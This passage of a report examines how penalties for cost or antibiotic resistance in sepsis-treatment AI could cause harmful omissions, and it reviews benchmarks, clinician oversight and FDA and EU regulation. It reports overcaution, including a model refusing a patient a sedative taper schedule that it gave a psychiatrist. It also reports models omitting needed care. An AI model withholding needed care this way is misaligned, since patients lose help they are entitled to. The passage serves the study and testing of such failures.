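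The time from arrival to the first active dose reflects both delays and wrong drugs. The hospital should report the share of patients who waited more than one hour, or more than three hours in milder illness, rather than the median, because 15 of the 50 patients could wait two days without changing the median much. Patients who died before receiving an active drug should count as having waited too long. For patients with negative cultures, nobody can tell which drug was active, so the hospital has to use the time to the first antibiotic.

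The count of transfers to intensive care should include those in the first two days, which the INSPIRE pneumonia trial left out of its main analysis. The hospital should report all these measures, and deaths, separately for patients in shock, patients with earlier resistant infections, patients with missing test results, and any other group for whom the predictions may be poor. It should grade severity independently, or the monitoring would also record patient 3 as having a bladder infection. Each record should also include the date, the program version, the penalty weight, the drug the program recommended and the drug the doctor gave.

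### Language models

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have no penalty weight that a tester can set to zero. They may still trade the patient's benefit against cost or resistance because of their training or because a hospital instructs them to limit broad-spectrum drugs. A tester can instead vary the instructions, giving the model the same case with no instruction, with a request to consider cost, and with increasingly strong requests to spare antibiotics. The model passes if no instruction makes it delay treatment in septic shock or choose a drug with clearly lower coverage.

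The tester can also estimate the penalty's implicit weight by stating each drug's coverage and widening the gap until the model switches to the broad drug. If the model switches only at a gap of five percentage points in septic shock, its choices lower survival by up to 0.5 percentage points. That equals a penalty of one death per 200 courses, about 31 times the average harm. Each version of a case needs many runs, because a model that withholds the drug once in 50 runs would pass a single run 98% of the time.

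Many safety tests for language models count only harm from what a model says or does. Two recent benchmarks also count harmful omissions, which are how an overriding penalty would usually cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

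These rates may overstate the danger, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. But every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, so anyone testing penalties should vary such details too. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, so a hospital cannot assume that an instruction will work as intended.

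*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios in which caution could conflict with good care, and scored harm from omissions separately from harm caused by what the models said. In one pair of scenarios, a patient has ten days left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose in all five answers to the patient, but gave one in all five answers to a psychiatrist. Across the five models that could be compared, omissions were worse when the question came from a patient. The wording and some clinical details also differed between the versions, so the asker's identity may not explain the whole gap.

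The benchmark also shows how a grader can miss omissions. Of 551 responses that a detailed evaluation had marked as harmful omissions, the main automatic judge gave 477 (86.6%) a score of zero for omission. Two physicians using the same scoring rules agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the missed omissions to the rules rather than the judge. A test for sepsis should check specific actions, such as whether the model recommended an active antibiotic within the hour, instead of using vague scores.

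Neither benchmark directly tests antibiotic choice in sepsis or varies instructions about cost or stewardship. The NOHARM cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, and its raters considered only harm to the patient. Gringras selected scenarios that made several models overcautious, so those results do not show how often models omit care in ordinary use. The studies show that harmful omissions are common enough to need their own test, but not that penalties for harm to others cause these omissions.

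### The clinician's final say

Many hospitals would rely on the doctor to reject dangerous advice. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six cases each, with conventional resources, with a chatbot or with any tool they liked. The physicians did better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations that the chatbot had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the chatbot's. Doctors in the INSPIRE trials also kept most of their original orders after seeing a prompt.

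This evidence shows that doctors do not simply obey software, but it does not show that they reject its advice when they should. The researchers did not plant harmful recommendations, and the physicians were not treating an emergency. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. It grows when a decision is urgent, because the doctor has less time to consider other information.

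A doctor can correct a penalty only if it is visible, and has no chance to do so if the system orders drugs by itself. Requiring a person to sign off adds little if that person is not free to disagree, which is part of the dispute over nH Predict, an insurer's tool.

Some systems determine when to involve a doctor. Boominathan and colleagues let their algorithm leave the decision to the doctor and gave it a small bonus for doing so. In the cases the algorithm kept, it chose fewer inactive treatments than doctors did, and the difference grew from 2.0 to 3.1 per hundred patients as the share of cases it handed back rose from 45% to 85%. This is a sensible way to limit interruptions in bladder infections, but the algorithm applies the same penalty to the doctor's choice as to its own.

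An overriding penalty would also distort the algorithm's decision to hand a case back to the doctor. Suppose a designer put half the weight on effectiveness and half on using a narrow drug, then added a bonus of 0.1 for handing the case back. If the doctor would choose a broad drug that was certain to work, handing the case back would score 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A narrow drug with coverage $f$ would score $0.5f + 0.5$, so the algorithm would keep the case whenever $f$ exceeded 20%. For patients in shock, the rule for involving a doctor should depend on severity and coverage and include no penalty.

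### How regulators treat urgent decisions

American law exempts decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's non-binding guidance says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

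The same guidance is more lenient about a program that suggests one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A program could therefore avoid device regulation when it advises on bladder infections, but probably not when it chooses the first drug in septic shock. A program that shows a single drug because a penalty has excluded a better one would not clearly qualify either.

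Under the guidance, software should explain how it ranks treatments. In one example, a program that ranks cancer drugs shows the doctor the basis for the ranking and the studies behind it. The guidance includes no example of a penalty for resistance, but by the same reasoning, an antibiotic program should disclose its penalty.

A device can pass regulatory review without anyone having tested such a penalty. In May 2026, Health IT Outcomes published *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, Bayesian Health's announcement that the FDA had cleared its monitor. The monitor flags possible sepsis, which is a different task from choosing the drug.

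In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes language models. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and by how serious a wrong output would be. A model that ordered antibiotics for septic shock on its own would rank high on both. The FDA also asks whether developers could offset greater uncertainty before release with strong monitoring afterwards. That would be a poor way to handle an overriding penalty, because developers can find one with a weight sweep before anyone is harmed.

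The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

The EU AI Act classes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives clinical decision software as an example. Amendments have delayed the duties for high-risk systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these amendments as in force since July. The European Parliament gives the new starting date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. Until then, European hospitals can require a weight sweep as a condition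 of purchase.
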